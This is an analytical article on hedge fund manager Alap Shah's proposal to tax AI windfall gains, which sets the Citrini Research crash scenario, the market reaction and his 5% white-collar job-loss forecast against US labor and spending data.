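# Alap Shah's call for a windfall tax on AI

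## What Shah said, and why markets were listening

In a Bloomberg TV interview on 24 February 2026, Alap Shah, a hedge fund manager and software entrepreneur, urged governments to consider taxing the gains from artificial intelligence (AI). Two days earlier, the investment newsletter Citrini Research had published a fictional story, based on an idea of Shah's, in which AI wrecks the US economy. The next day, a Monday, several companies that appear in the story lost 6% to 9% of their market value.

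Shah's proposal, which takes up one sentence of Bloomberg Law's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026), is that governments should consider taxing "incremental or windfall gains from AI". An incremental gain is any increase in profit over an earlier period, whatever the cause. A windfall gain is only the profit above a stated normal level, which the owner did not need in order to invest. Shah wanted the tax because he expects AI to take over the work of many white-collar workers, and their lost pay to reduce the consumer spending on which the US economy depends.

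### An investor who also builds AI products

Shah is the founder and chief investment officer of Lotus Technology Management, a hedge fund firm in Orlando, Florida. The notes to his Hidden Forces podcast interview, *Why History Can't Prepare Us for What's Coming*, describe Lotus as a long-short equity fund, which means it owns some shares hoping they will rise and bets that others will fall. Shah also co-founded Littlebird, whose AI agent reads what is on a user's screen to answer questions and carry out tasks. Before that he co-founded and ran Sentieo, a search tool for financial research that he built to solve his own problems as an investor. Sentieo had more than 1,000 institutional clients when AlphaSense, a larger company, bought it (in 2022, according to Zonebourse). He previously held investment jobs at the hedge funds Citadel and Viking Global.

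Shah has spent years selling software that does office work, and even his opponents grant that he knows the subject. The blogger annode, in *The Compact Is the Cage*, calls him "a serious man" but his conclusions thoroughly wrong.

People listened to Shah on 24 February because of the Citrini story. Lotus is new, and its fund is too small to move the US stock market by trading. The firm registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in August 2025, according to FINTRX's directory entry *Lotus*. Hedgefundslist's entry, also titled *Lotus*, lists $405 million in gross assets for the fund and a staff of 30.

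### The Citrini note

James van Geelen founded Citrini in 2023, and by February 2026 it had more than 119,000 subscribers. It published the story as *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, and the memo inside is titled *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (Citrini Research, 2026). Headlines that call Shah its author slightly overstate his role. According to the preface, Shah posed the question, he and Citrini brainstormed the answer, and Citrini wrote the text; the acknowledgements credit him as a co-author who contributed the idea. Van Geelen spent 100 hours on the essay, according to Brady's *The viral 'Ghost GDP' essay predicting a devastating AI doom loop* (2026). Shah wrote the companion essays in the series, and one of them became the American Prosperity Compact, the policy plan he published in March.

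The note is written as a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. Unemployment has just reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, is 38% below its October 2026 peak. Both result from a loop in which AI improves, companies need fewer office staff, laid-off workers spend less, and the companies that sold to them protect their profits by buying more AI and cutting more staff. Output still grows in the national accounts, but less and less of it reaches households as pay. Citrini calls such output "ghost GDP". The damage spreads from software companies to delivery apps, card issuers and insurers, then to the funds that lent to software companies, and eventually threatens the $13 trillion US mortgage market. In the last lines, Citrini returns to the real date, February 2026, and says that share prices are near their record and that none of the memo's feedback loops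 has begun. Citrini calls the memo "a scenario, not a prediction" and is certain that some of it will not happen.

In the story, politicians in 2028 are arguing over help for displaced workers, which they would fund partly by borrowing and partly by taxing inference compute, the computing power a trained model uses to answer requests. A more radical bill would give the public a claim on the returns from AI infrastructure and pay dividends to households. In the interview, Shah instead called for a tax on gains, which would apply only where somebody has made money. A tax on computing power would also apply to unprofitable uses of AI.

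### How much of the sell-off was Citrini's doing

On Monday 23 February the S&P 500 fell 1.0% to 6,837.75, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 1.7% and the Nasdaq composite fell 1.1%. A fund that tracks software shares lost nearly 5%, leaving it about 35% below its September 2025 peak. These moves were large for one day, though nowhere near a crash, and Citrini's note was not the only explanation for them. *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, the Associated Press report for the day (Choe, 2026), puts President Trump's new 15% tariffs first and the fear of AI second, and does not mention Citrini. But *Stocks hit by AI-disruption fears as IBM tumbles*, Nazareth's market report for Bloomberg, links the losses in technology, delivery and payment shares to Citrini's account of the risks.

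The falls in individual companies' shares are more informative than the indexes. The table lists some of the largest falls and each company's role in the story. Most of the closing figures come from Briefing.com's *AI-disruption fears send major averages lower* (2026).

| Company | Fall on 23 February | Part in the Citrini story | Explanation in that day's market reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Express | 7.2% | Worst hit of the card companies | Fear that AI will slow spending by high earners |
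| Capital One | 8.8% | Loses card fees as AI agents pay by other means | The same fear |
| DoorDash | more than 6.5% | Loses customers and drivers to rivals built with AI | Citrini's account of the risks |
| KKR | 8.9% | Falls when loans to software companies go bad | Weak software shares, and limits on withdrawals at another lender, Blue Owl |
| IBM | 13.1% | None | Anthropic said its coding tool can modernise COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM machines |
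| CrowdStrike | 9.8% | None | A new Anthropic tool that scans code for security flaws |

The falls in American Express, Capital One and DoorDash shares are the best evidence that Citrini's note moved prices. Investors feared that highly paid people would stop spending and that software agents would shop around. Those fears came from the note, and no rival product came out that day that could explain the falls. It is doubtful that the note moved KKR's shares. IBM had its worst day since October 2000, for reasons unrelated to the note.

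Investors had also been selling the likely losers from AI for weeks. On 12 February, ten days before the note appeared, the S&P 500 fell 1.6%, more than it did on the 23rd. The advertising software company AppLovin fell 19.7% that day, as Fortune (2026) reported, even though it had just announced higher-than-expected profit. The note seems to have spread an existing fear to companies that had so far escaped the selling. It named them, often with their stock market codes, and described in detail how each would lose its business.

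The economist Paul Krugman was still puzzled that an essay with no new facts could move the stock market. His *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* compares it with Orson Welles's radio play about a Martian invasion, and he thinks the play's date, 1938, added to its effect. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) reports a suggestion that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction", and "partly" seems right. Within days, the trading firm Citadel Securities took the unusual step of responding to a work of fiction, publishing a rebuttal by its strategist Frank Flight that Fortune (2026) covered at length.

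Shah said he had expected "a small reaction" but that the actual one was "definitely larger than we expected". By the time he spoke, share prices in Asia were supporting the other half of his view. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, which make the chips that AI runs on, each rose more than 2.5% to record highs on 24 February.

### What he said, and what Bloomberg said for him

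The Taipei Times printed the fullest text of Bloomberg's report on the interview. The report quotes Shah directly on his trades, his surprise at the market, the ease of firing people in the United States, automation in China, and the months ahead. His call for a tax appears only in Bloomberg's paraphrase, as does the 5% figure, which was the most widely repeated.

Bloomberg reported that Shah "sketched out a scenario" in which employers could cut 5% of white-collar workers within 18 months, or by about August 2027. Invezz's *Citrini report co-author urges AI tax after report sparks sell-off* presents the same remark as something Shah "estimates", but a person can sketch a scenario without thinking it likely. Neither report gives any probability that Shah attached to it. It is also unclear whether he meant layoffs or a net fall in white-collar employment. Employment would hardly change if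 employers laid off 5% of their office staff and hired most of them back into other posts, whereas a 5% drop in white-collar employment as a whole would be a severe recession for half of the workforce (the note puts white-collar workers at 50% of US employment). Anyone who wants to check the figure against payroll data has to choose between these readings first.

Shah argued that without a tax, rising unemployment would reduce household spending, and that the United States would be among the countries worst affected. Over the next five years, he would watch American white-collar jobs as the main gauge of AI's effects. He expects the effects to show up there fastest, saying it is "much easier to fire folks" in the US than elsewhere.

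Shah cited China as an example of the same process at a later stage. Automation there has "rolled through the economy in a big way", he said. According to Bloomberg's summary of his other comments, the average Chinese firm can do far more with fewer workers and increasingly chooses not to hire, which weakens consumer demand. Shah thought the US could go the same way within two years. The comparison is slightly at odds with the remark about firing. In China, as he describes it, the harm comes from jobs that firms never create, which can happen just as easily where dismissing people is hard. If so, Europe has less protection than the remark suggests.

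Shah predicted more swings in share prices in the near term, including those of software companies: "We are entering a really highly volatile time in the markets." He expected the main winners to be chipmakers, data centers and foundation labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train large general-purpose AI models. He put insurers and banks, which earn money as intermediaries, among the likely losers.

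The reports contain almost nothing about the tax itself. They give no rate and do not say whether "gains" means companies' profits or shareholders' profits from rising AI shares. The phrase "incremental or windfall" also leaves open which of two baselines would be used to measure those gains. It is unclear who would pay. Shah's list of winners suggests chipmakers, data center owners and AI labs, but a bank that replaces a thousand clerks with software has also gained from AI, and may have gained more than the lab that sold it the software. Bloomberg says only that the money is meant "to cushion job losses". The tax would support consumer spending only if the government passed the money on to households, and Shah did not specify on air how or how quickly it would do that. His March plan supplied a good deal of this missing detail.

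### What Shah stood to gain

Shah said in the interview that Lotus had a financial stake in the subject. The firm had "a set of shorts out" against businesses it expects AI to disrupt, including, according to Invezz, some of the companies in the Citrini note.

A short position is a bet that a price will fall. The investor borrows shares, sells them at once, and later buys the same number back to return to the lender. The investor keeps the difference if the price has dropped, minus a fee for the loan, and loses money if it has risen. The loss has no upper limit because the price can keep rising. American Express closed at $321.24 on 23 February, down $24.94, so anyone who had shorted it at the previous close was ahead by 7.2% after one trading day. Shah did not say which companies Lotus had shorted or how much money was involved, so outsiders cannot work out what the firm made that Monday.

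On the other side, Shah said, "we own a lot of semiconductors". Public filings support this only in part. Large US fund managers must list their holdings of US-traded shares every quarter, and Blarkad's *Lotus Technology Management, LP* (2026) gives the list for 31 December 2025, which has 147 positions worth $180 million. The chipmaker Micron accounts for about $4 million of that, or 2%. The biggest shareholdings were in Victoria's Secret, Abercrombie & Fitch and Tapestry, the owner of Coach, which all depend on spending that people can put off or give up. By 31 March 2026, the date of the next list Blarkad reproduces, Lotus had sold all of its shares in the first two and most of its stake in Tapestry. The listed holdings were then worth $27 million, including $7.7 million in a fund of semiconductor shares. This shift fits what Shah was saying in public. But neither list shows what Lotus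 held on 24 February, and both leave out short positions and shares listed only abroad, so he may well have owned more chip stocks than they suggest.

It is normal for a hedge fund manager to hold positions that match his opinions. Still, his warning that AI will ruin certain companies can make him money as soon as other investors believe it, whether or not it comes true, which is a good reason to check his numbers against someone else's data. His call for a tax, however, runs against his own holdings, because a tax on AI gains would reduce chipmakers' after-tax profits and therefore the value of their shares, which he said he owned a lot of. That makes it hard to write the proposal off as a trading tactic, though he risked little by making it. He was not urging a legislature to pass a pending bill, and a fund can sell its chip shares in an afternoon.

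## Could 5% of white-collar jobs go in 18 months?

Five percent of US white-collar workers is about 4.1 million people, or 2.5% of all workers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), 163.6 million people had jobs in October 2026. Citrini uses a white-collar share of half, which is 81.8 million people.

Half is a fair estimate of the white-collar share of jobs, though it depends on who counts as white-collar. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, managers and professionals held 44.9% of jobs in October, and office and administrative staff held another 9.9%. That 55% total includes nurses, doctors and schoolteachers, who are not the people Shah has in mind. Without health practitioners and educators, the share is about 42%. So 5% of white-collar jobs could be from 3.4 million to 4.5 million jobs.

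The effect on unemployment depends on how many of the people who lose these jobs find other work. In October, 7.1 million people were unemployed, or 4.1% of the labor force. With another 4.1 million job losses, the rate would be 6.5% if none of those workers found a new job, 5.3% if half did and 4.7% if three-quarters did. These figures assume that the rest keep looking, because the official rate generally leaves out anyone who has not looked for a job in the past four weeks. If all 4.1 million stopped looking, the rate would be 4.2%. The number of white-collar jobs is therefore a better test of Shah's figure than the unemployment rate.

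It also matters whether Shah meant layoffs or a net loss of jobs. Employers lay off many people even in good times. Carter (2026), in *Job Market*, puts US layoffs in October at 1.567 million, about 1% of payroll jobs. At that rate, 18 months of ordinary layoffs come to 28 million, equal to nearly 18% of all jobs (some people would lose a job more than once). Office workers face less risk than builders or waiters, but even at a third of the average rate, about 6% of them would be laid off in 18 months without AI. Shah's 5% would therefore be normal as a count of layoffs, and is a warning only if it means a net loss, with 4.1 million fewer white-collar jobs in August 2027 than in February 2026.

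### Why the jobs might not come back

The usual reply to such warnings is that new technology has always created more jobs than it destroyed. Citrini Research accepts that this has been true for two centuries, and gives the example of cash machines, which made bank branches cheaper to run. Banks then opened more branches, and the number of tellers rose for twenty years.

Citrini thinks AI is different because all those new jobs needed a person to do them, whereas AI "improves at the very tasks humans would redeploy to". A programmer who loses a job cannot move into managing AI systems if AI can manage them too. Citrini's scenario includes some new work, such as AI safety research and maintaining infrastructure, but dozens of old jobs disappear for each new one, and the new ones pay far less. Citrini gives no evidence for that ratio.

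The argument depends on speed and on how much of each job AI can do. If AI can handle two of an accountant's ten tasks, the accountant has more time for the other eight, and cheaper accounting may attract more clients. The job disappears only when AI can do nearly all of it. Even then, the accountant is stuck only if AI also takes over similar occupations before he or she can retrain.

Not all the displaced workers in the story stay unemployed. One, a product manager on $180,000 a year, ends up driving for Uber for $45,000. Total employment is then unchanged, but there is one fewer white-collar job and the household has much less to spend.

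Shah also expects companies to stop hiring before they start firing, which is more plausible. A company that leaves a post empty pays no severance and attracts no headlines. Suppose 1% of a company's staff leave voluntarily each month. If it replaces none of them, it will be about 17% smaller after 18 months. To shrink by 5%, it would need to leave only about three in ten of those posts empty. Employers could therefore reach Shah's figure without mass layoffs.

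Shah draws a comparison with China, where he sees this kind of loss in firms choosing not to hire. The comparison is a reason to look for AI's effects in hiring, but it is much weaker support for the idea that displaced workers will have nowhere to go. Automation in China has mostly been in factories, and a factory worker can still move to a job that the machines cannot do. China's weak job market also has other causes, including a long property slump.

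### White-collar employment since February

In the Citrini story, US job openings fall below 5.5 million in October 2026, leaving about 1.7 unemployed people for every opening. White-collar openings collapse, while construction, healthcare and the trades hold up. There were actually 7.739 million openings that month, the most since May 2024 according to Carter, and about 0.9 unemployed people for each. Neil Irwin of Axios reported that finance and professional services, which he describes as vulnerable to AI, led the increase (Irwin (2026), *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*).

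Citrini had called its memo a scenario, so a wrong number does not refute it. But a drop in job openings was supposed to be the earliest sign of trouble, and openings rose instead. However, hiring rates held steady in October, so employers were advertising more jobs without filling them any faster.

The employment figures do not show a fall either. In February 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 88.3 million white-collar workers, made up of 71.9 million managers and professionals and 16.4 million office and administrative staff. By October the total had risen by 1.7 million to 90.0 million. If jobs were falling steadily towards a 5% loss over 18 months, the total would have dropped by about 2 million. Part of the increase is seasonal, since these figures are unadjusted and more people work in October than in February. The seasonal increase for the whole economy was about 1.3 million.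 Even if all of that were in white-collar jobs, they would still be up by 400,000.

The seasonally adjusted number of people who had permanently lost a job and were still looking for another fell from 2.04 million in February to 1.73 million in October. A wave of white-collar layoffs should have raised it.

Comparing figures with those from a year earlier avoids the seasonal problem. A government shutdown stopped the October 2025 survey, so the best available comparison is between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. The table uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by sex, occupation, class of worker, full- or part-time status*.

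| Occupation group | Third quarter 2025 (millions) | Third quarter 2026 (millions) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 20.94 | 21.23 | +1.4% |
| Business and financial operations | 10.20 | 10.09 | -1.1% |
| Computer and mathematical | 6.78 | 6.98 | +3.0% |
| Architecture and engineering | 3.55 | 3.65 | +2.6% |
| Legal | 1.95 | 1.76 | -9.5% |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 3.60 | 3.40 | -5.5% |
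| Office and administrative support | 16.53 | 16.23 | -1.8% |
| Health practitioners and technicians | 10.21 | 10.74 | +5.2% |

White-collar employment, broadly defined, rose 0.6% over the year, but health and education accounted for all of that growth. Without them, it fell 0.1%, from 68.12 million to 68.06 million. The bureau changed its population estimates in January 2026, which makes the two years slightly harder to compare, but this narrower group's share of all jobs also barely changed. White-collar employment outside health and education has therefore stopped growing, but it has not fallen by anything close to 5%.

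The apparent drop in legal jobs may just be sampling error. The figures come from a survey of about 60,000 households, and the bureau considers a monthly change in even total employment statistically significant only if it is at least about 650,000. The bureau's separate survey of employers found that legal services firms employed 1.9% more people in October 2026 than a year earlier. If AI had removed almost a tenth of legal jobs, law firms' payrolls should have shrunk too.

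The fall in office and administrative jobs is easier to believe, because employers in related industries also report losses. Over the year to October, insurers and related businesses lost 90,000 jobs (3.0%) and computer systems design firms lost 26,000 (1.1%). The information industry, which includes publishing, film and data processing, lost 119,000 (4.2%). Business support services, which include call centers, lost 21,000 (3.3%). Answering customers' questions is among the easiest office work to hand to a chatbot, so AI may well have caused some of the losses in business support.

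Together these industries lost about 256,000 jobs. That is one-sixteenth of 4.1 million, even if AI caused all the losses, which it clearly did not. Telecommunications and film account for 55,000 of the jobs lost in information, and telephone companies were shrinking long before AI chatbots were available. Over the same year, the professional and business services sector as a whole, which includes law firms, consultancies and software contractors, gained 269,000 jobs.

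### Young workers

Totals like these can hide a decline in entry-level hiring. The best-known evidence of such a decline comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to follow employment by age and occupation from late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, and compared workers within the same firm so that a bad year at one company would not distort the result.

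Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady, and in some cases grew. The losses were concentrated where people use AI to replace work rather than to help with it. This matches Shah's account of hiring, in which companies keep their experienced staff and take on fewer beginners.

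The number of jobs involved is still modest. About 14.7 million Americans aged 20 to 24 are employed. If a fifth of them work in the most exposed occupations, a 13% shortfall in those occupations is a little under 400,000 jobs, and it took almost three years to develop.

It is unclear whether the job market has worsened for young people during 2026. Unemployment among 20- to 24-year-olds was 7.4% in February and 7.5% in October, while the overall rate fell from 4.4% to 4.1%. Young people missed that improvement, but their rate had been higher, at 8.3%, in February 2025. These figures cover all young workers, including waiters and warehouse staff, so they are weak evidence about junior analysts.

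### Why it is hard to tell what AI has done

In late February 2026, the payments company Block announced that it would cut roughly 4,000 jobs, close to half its staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, attributed the cuts to AI. About a thousand cuts of that size would be needed to reach 4.1 million jobs. Dorsey's explanation may also be incomplete, because Block had hired heavily during the pandemic and investors would rather hear that a company is ahead in AI than that it hired too many people.

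That problem goes well beyond Block. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* that weak job growth over the past few years suggests many companies think they overhired. Announcements can also understate AI's role, because companies don't announce the jobs they decide not to advertise.

The supply of workers has changed too. The US labor force has shrunk by 1 million in a year, according to Michael Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Fiscal Times, 2026). Employment grew by an average of 71,000 jobs a month in 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). In earlier years that would have been a sign of trouble. But the economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that with net immigration near zero, even the recent average of 47,000 a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising.

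The November jobs figures can be read in opposite ways. Economists had expected about 90,000 new jobs, but employment fell by 6,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment still fell to 4.0% because 178,000 people left the labor force. Carl Weinberg, the chief economist at High Frequency Economics, called the report "awesomely strong". He thinks employers cannot add many jobs because almost everyone who wants one already has one. Someone worried about AI could take the same numbers as a sign that employers have stopped hiring and people have given up looking, and the totals are consistent with both readings.

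AI also creates jobs, at least while companies are building the infrastructure for it. Rainey partly credits AI investment for the 13,000 manufacturing jobs added in November. In a national total, a new job in a server factory offsets a lost one in an insurance office, but the insurance clerk is unlikely to get the factory job.

### Citadel's reply, nine months later

Frank Flight's rebuttal for Citadel Securities, *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026), appeared on the day of Shah's interview. Besides its argument about demand after people lose their pay, it presents evidence that AI was not displacing many workers and was unlikely to do so soon. Unemployment was 4.28%, and advertisements for software engineers on the job site Indeed were up 11% on the year before. The share of adults using AI at work every day was stable, and data centers were creating construction jobs.

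Flight's broad conclusion that the labor market data showed little sign of AI has held up. Unemployment is lower than it was when he wrote. Employment in computer and mathematical occupations is up 3% on the year, which fits the rise in job advertisements. Construction employment has grown by 58,000 since February. Over the year to October, contractors in trades such as wiring and plumbing gained 101,000 jobs on non-residential projects and lost 36,000 on housing, roughly as one would expect from a boom in data centers.

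The evidence from job advertisements now looks weaker. Advertisement numbers are volatile, and software advertisements had fallen so far since 2022 that the 11% rise began from a low base. Bain's *Global Job Market Trends* (2026) compares advertisements in June 2025 and June 2026 and finds declines in every type of work, from 7% in engineering to 37% in research, design and development. These figures cover ten large markets, so they do not contradict the rise in US openings, but they make it risky to rely heavily on a single series from a single country. Bain warns that employment may hold up better than advertisements.

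Flight's figures on daily use were never strong evidence. He reasoned that if AI were about to displace workers, the share of people using it daily at work would be rising steeply. But in a survey of this kind, someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email counts the same as someone who directs AI agents all day. Displacement would mean fewer people doing more work with AI, so a company could cut half its staff without any increase in the number of daily users.

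He also argued, without relying on any one month's data, that replacing white-collar workers would take vastly more computing power than companies use now, and that the extra demand would raise its price. Employers would have no reason to switch wherever computing costs more than a person's wages. In a follow-up two months later, *The Economics of Intelligence*, Flight (2026) added that the computing a task needs rises with the square of its complexity.

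Suppose, for example, that a simple task costs $20 in computing if AI does it and $60 in wages if a person does. A task three times as complex would need nine times the computing, or $180. If wages rise only in line with complexity, they also come to $180, and the employer saves nothing by using AI. Employers would then use AI for the simpler tasks and people for the harder ones.

This is a good reason to expect displacement to be gradual, but the limit depends on the price of computing. If that price halves, the break-even point in the example moves from tasks three times as complex to tasks six times as complex. Citrini assumes that AI will keep getting cheaper, while Flight assumes that demand will push its price up. Flight's assumption seems safer until August 2027, because data centers and power supplies take time to build, but it looks much less safe over ten years.

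### A slower forecast that is closer than it looks

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel prize-winning economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is one of the best-known skeptics about AI's economic effects. In July 2026 he told Benjamin Guggenheim of WP Intelligence that AI would "definitely" be able to do 10% of tasks or jobs within ten years, which Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* as a forecast of 10% job displacement. Acemoglu said the disruption would be "huge", but he considered it unrealistic to expect AI agents to do 40% or 50% of entry-level jobs within a couple of years. He attributed that claim to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

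Shah's forecast implies job losses at about 1.7 times the pace of the forecast by Acemoglu, a prominent skeptic. The gap is smaller than their percentages suggest because Shah's 5% applies only to white-collar workers, while Acemoglu's 10% applies to all workers. Ten percent of today's jobs is 16.4 million, or about 2.5 million every 18 months if spread evenly over ten years, compared with Shah's 4.1 million.

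The real gap is probably wider. Acemoglu was talking about work that AI can do, and employers may take years to hand that work to AI or may give the same people other work. New technology also tends to spread slowly at first, so the first 18 months of his decade would probably bring fewer than 2.5 million job losses. Shah's figure also only makes sense as a net loss, after subtracting any new white-collar jobs, while Acemoglu's doesn't account for new jobs.

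But Acemoglu has been moving toward Shah's view. He told Guggenheim he was surprised by how AI accelerated in late 2025 and early 2026, particularly in coding and other simple cognitive tasks. That month he joined more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, in a statement that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster.

A 5% net loss by August 2027 now looks unlikely. White-collar employment in October was no lower than in February, so employers would have to cut a net 400,000-plus jobs a month for the remaining ten months. The entire US economy lost 6,000 jobs in November. A smaller loss, mainly among people starting their careers, is much easier to imagine, and would come largely from companies advertising fewer jobs.

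## Would lost salaries drag down the economy?

Losing 5% of white-collar jobs would be hard on the people who held them, but most other Americans would notice only if the damage spread. Shah expects it to spread through the loop that Citrini Research describes, in which laid-off workers spend less and the companies that lose sales replace more of their staff with AI.

In the Citrini story, the software company ServiceNow charges its customers for each employee who uses its product. Because of AI, the customers cut 15% of their staff and cancel 15% of their licenses. ServiceNow responds by laying off 15% of its own workers and spending the savings on AI. Each company makes a sensible decision given what the others are doing, but they all end up with fewer customers.

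### Ghost GDP and the missing brake

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of what a country produces. According to Citrini, 56% of US GDP went to workers in 2024, and they spend most of their pay on things that other companies produce. Citrini uses the term "ghost GDP" for output that does not reach households as pay. Its example is a cluster of AI chips in North Dakota that does the work of 10,000 office workers in Manhattan. GDP does not fall, because the work still gets done, but the office workers no longer have that pay to spend. In Citrini's story, labor's share of GDP drops to 46% by 2028. That is a 10-point drop in four years, while the real share took fifty years to fall 8 points, from 64% to 56%.

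An ordinary recession eventually helps to end itself. If builders put up too many houses, they stop building, interest rates fall, and cheaper loans bring buyers back. Citrini says the AI loop has "no natural brake" because it expects companies to keep buying AI even as their sales fall, since AI replaces staff who cost much more. It imagines a company that cuts its yearly spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. The company's total costs fall from $105 million to $90 million, so even a struggling company can afford the change.

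That explains why AI purchases might survive a recession, but the damage would grow without limit only if each round of lost sales were at least as large as the last. Suppose each dollar of lost sales leads companies to cut enough pay to remove another 50 cents of sales. The next round removes 25 cents, the one after that 12.5 cents, and the total loss comes to $2. If each round is 80% as large as the one before, the total is $5. Citrini doesn't estimate how large each round would be relative to the last, though it does put numbers on the step from lost jobs to lost spending.

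### Do the spending figures add up?

Citrini says white-collar workers account for roughly 75% of discretionary spending, which is spending people can put off or give up, such as on travel and restaurant meals. It also says a 2% fall in white-collar employment would reduce this spending by 3% to 4%. The second claim does not follow from the first. On average, 2% of white-collar workers account for 2% of that 75%, or 1.5% of discretionary spending. Even a 1.5% fall assumes that people who lose their jobs stop all such spending, though many would have savings, a working partner or another job.

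Professionals who still have jobs could account for the missing 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points by spending less out of caution. In the story, they are "spending like they might be next". The other 98% of white-collar workers would need to cut their discretionary spending by only 2% to 3.4% to make up the difference, which someone who has just watched a colleague lose a job might well do.

Citrini puts more weight on a different explanation, that the people losing their jobs are unusually big spenders. It says the top 10% of earners account for more than half of all US consumer spending, and the top 20% for about 65%. These shares are rough at best, because nobody records what each household spends. Surveys that ask people what they bought tend to show the rich with a smaller share than estimates that work backwards from income and wealth.

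Even if the shares are right, they do not easily produce a 3% to 4% fall in discretionary spending. Suppose they also hold for discretionary spending, and that everyone in the top tenth of earners is a white-collar worker. The remaining white-collar workers are then 40% of all workers but account for only 25% of the spending. A 2% fall in white-collar employment is 1% of all jobs. It would cut discretionary spending by 5% if everyone who loses a job is in the top tenth, and by about 0.6% if nobody is. For spending to fall by 3% to 4%, between 54% and 77% of the job losses would have to be in the top tenth, who make up only a fifth of white-collar workers.

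So far AI seems to have hurt young workers rather than top earners. The job losses in the Stanford payroll study were among 22- to 25-year-olds, few of whom are in the top tenth of earners. Many top earners also own shares or businesses, so they gain when profits rise. The more the economy depends on their spending, the more a rise in profits would support it.

Shah's 5% would reduce discretionary spending by 3.75% at the average ratio, and by 7.5% to 10% at Citrini's. *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026), from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, shows households saving at a rate of $1 trillion a year, or 4.1% of their after-tax income, which implies they were spending about $23 trillion. If a third of that is discretionary (an assumption, since the term has no fixed definition), spending would fall by about $290 billion at the average ratio and by $575 billion to $770 billion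 at Citrini's. If consumer spending is 70% of GDP, as Citrini says, the fall would be between 0.9% and 2.3% of GDP. A shock of that size could cause a recession if nothing offset it.

The larger figures are hard to explain by lost pay alone. If all 4.1 million people took the same pay cut as the product manager in the story, from $180,000 to $45,000, they would lose about $550 billion a year before tax. Most white-collar workers earn far less than $180,000, so the actual loss would probably be smaller. Much of the fall would therefore have to come from people who still have jobs but spend less because they are nervous. Fear can reduce spending faster than layoffs do, but it can also pass quickly if the layoffs stop.

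### Somebody receives the money

When Citrini's imaginary company cuts $30 million from its wage bill, it pays $15 million to AI suppliers and keeps the other $15 million as profit. The suppliers pay their own staff, electricity companies and chipmakers. The company's owners can spend, invest or save the profit. In its loop, Citrini follows the workers' lost spending closely but says much less about what everyone who receives this money does with it.

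Citadel Securities based its main economic objection on the equation Y = C + I + G + NX. Y is GDP, C is consumer spending, I is investment by businesses and in housing, G is government purchases, and NX is exports minus imports. The two sides are equal by definition, because statisticians treat everything a country produces as bought by someone. They count unsold goods as the company's own investment in inventory. So if AI raises output, at least one item on the right must rise too. Citadel concludes that output cannot keep rising while total demand collapses.

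Citadel is right about that, and it counts against the idea of output that nobody buys. But the equation also holds in a recession. If people want to save more than businesses want to invest, companies sell less, produce less and pay out less income, until saving and investment match at a lower level of output. The Citrini story includes such a recession, since real GDP has fallen for two quarters in a row by the second quarter of 2027. Whether AI would cause one depends on how people respond when wages turn into profits, which the equation doesn't describe.

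Suppose companies cut $100 million from their wage bills, produce as much as before, and keep all the savings as profit. The workers used to spend 90 cents of each dollar they earned, and the owners spend 40 cents of each extra dollar of profit. Workers' spending falls by $90 million and owners' spending rises by $40 million, so demand falls by $50 million. The 90-cent and 40-cent figures are invented, but Citadel accepts that owners spend less of each extra dollar than workers do. The table shows how other changes would alter the result, assuming customers spend 90 cents of each dollar they save through lower prices.

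| What else happens | Change in demand |
|---|---|
| Nothing | -$50 million |
| Companies invest $50 million of the profit in US-made buildings and equipment | None |
| Companies invest $50 million, but $30 million of it buys imported chips | -$30 million |
| Companies pass half of the savings on to customers as lower prices | -$25 million |
| Companies pass all of the savings on to customers | None |
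| The government taxes $50 million of the profit and gives it to the laid-off workers | -$25 million |
| The government borrows $50 million and gives it to the laid-off workers | -$5 million |

Each dollar the tax moves from owners to workers raises demand by 50 cents, because workers spend 90 cents of it and owners would have spent 40. To close the whole gap this way, the government would have to take all $100 million. If the owners would otherwise have invested everything they did not spend, the tax would lower demand by 10 cents per dollar. Taxing profits to support consumer spending therefore works best when owners would otherwise leave the money idle.

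### Lower prices and fixed debts

Krugman agrees that workers and investors whom AI hurts will spend less. But he argues that if AI makes companies much more productive, prices will fall, other Americans will be able to afford more, and their extra spending will make up the difference. He could not think of a case in which technology caused an economic crisis by wiping out an industry. The technology boom of the 1990s caused a recession only when it ended.

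Lower prices are also a good answer to much of the Citrini story. Many of the companies in it lose commissions, card fees or subscriptions that customers had forgotten to cancel. Customers keep that money and can spend it on something else, so the loss to DoorDash's shareholders, for example, would make people who order dinner slightly richer.

This works only as far as companies cut their prices. Strong competition may force them to, but a company with few rivals can keep the savings as profit. Prices may also take years to adjust, while a laid-off worker loses a salary at once.

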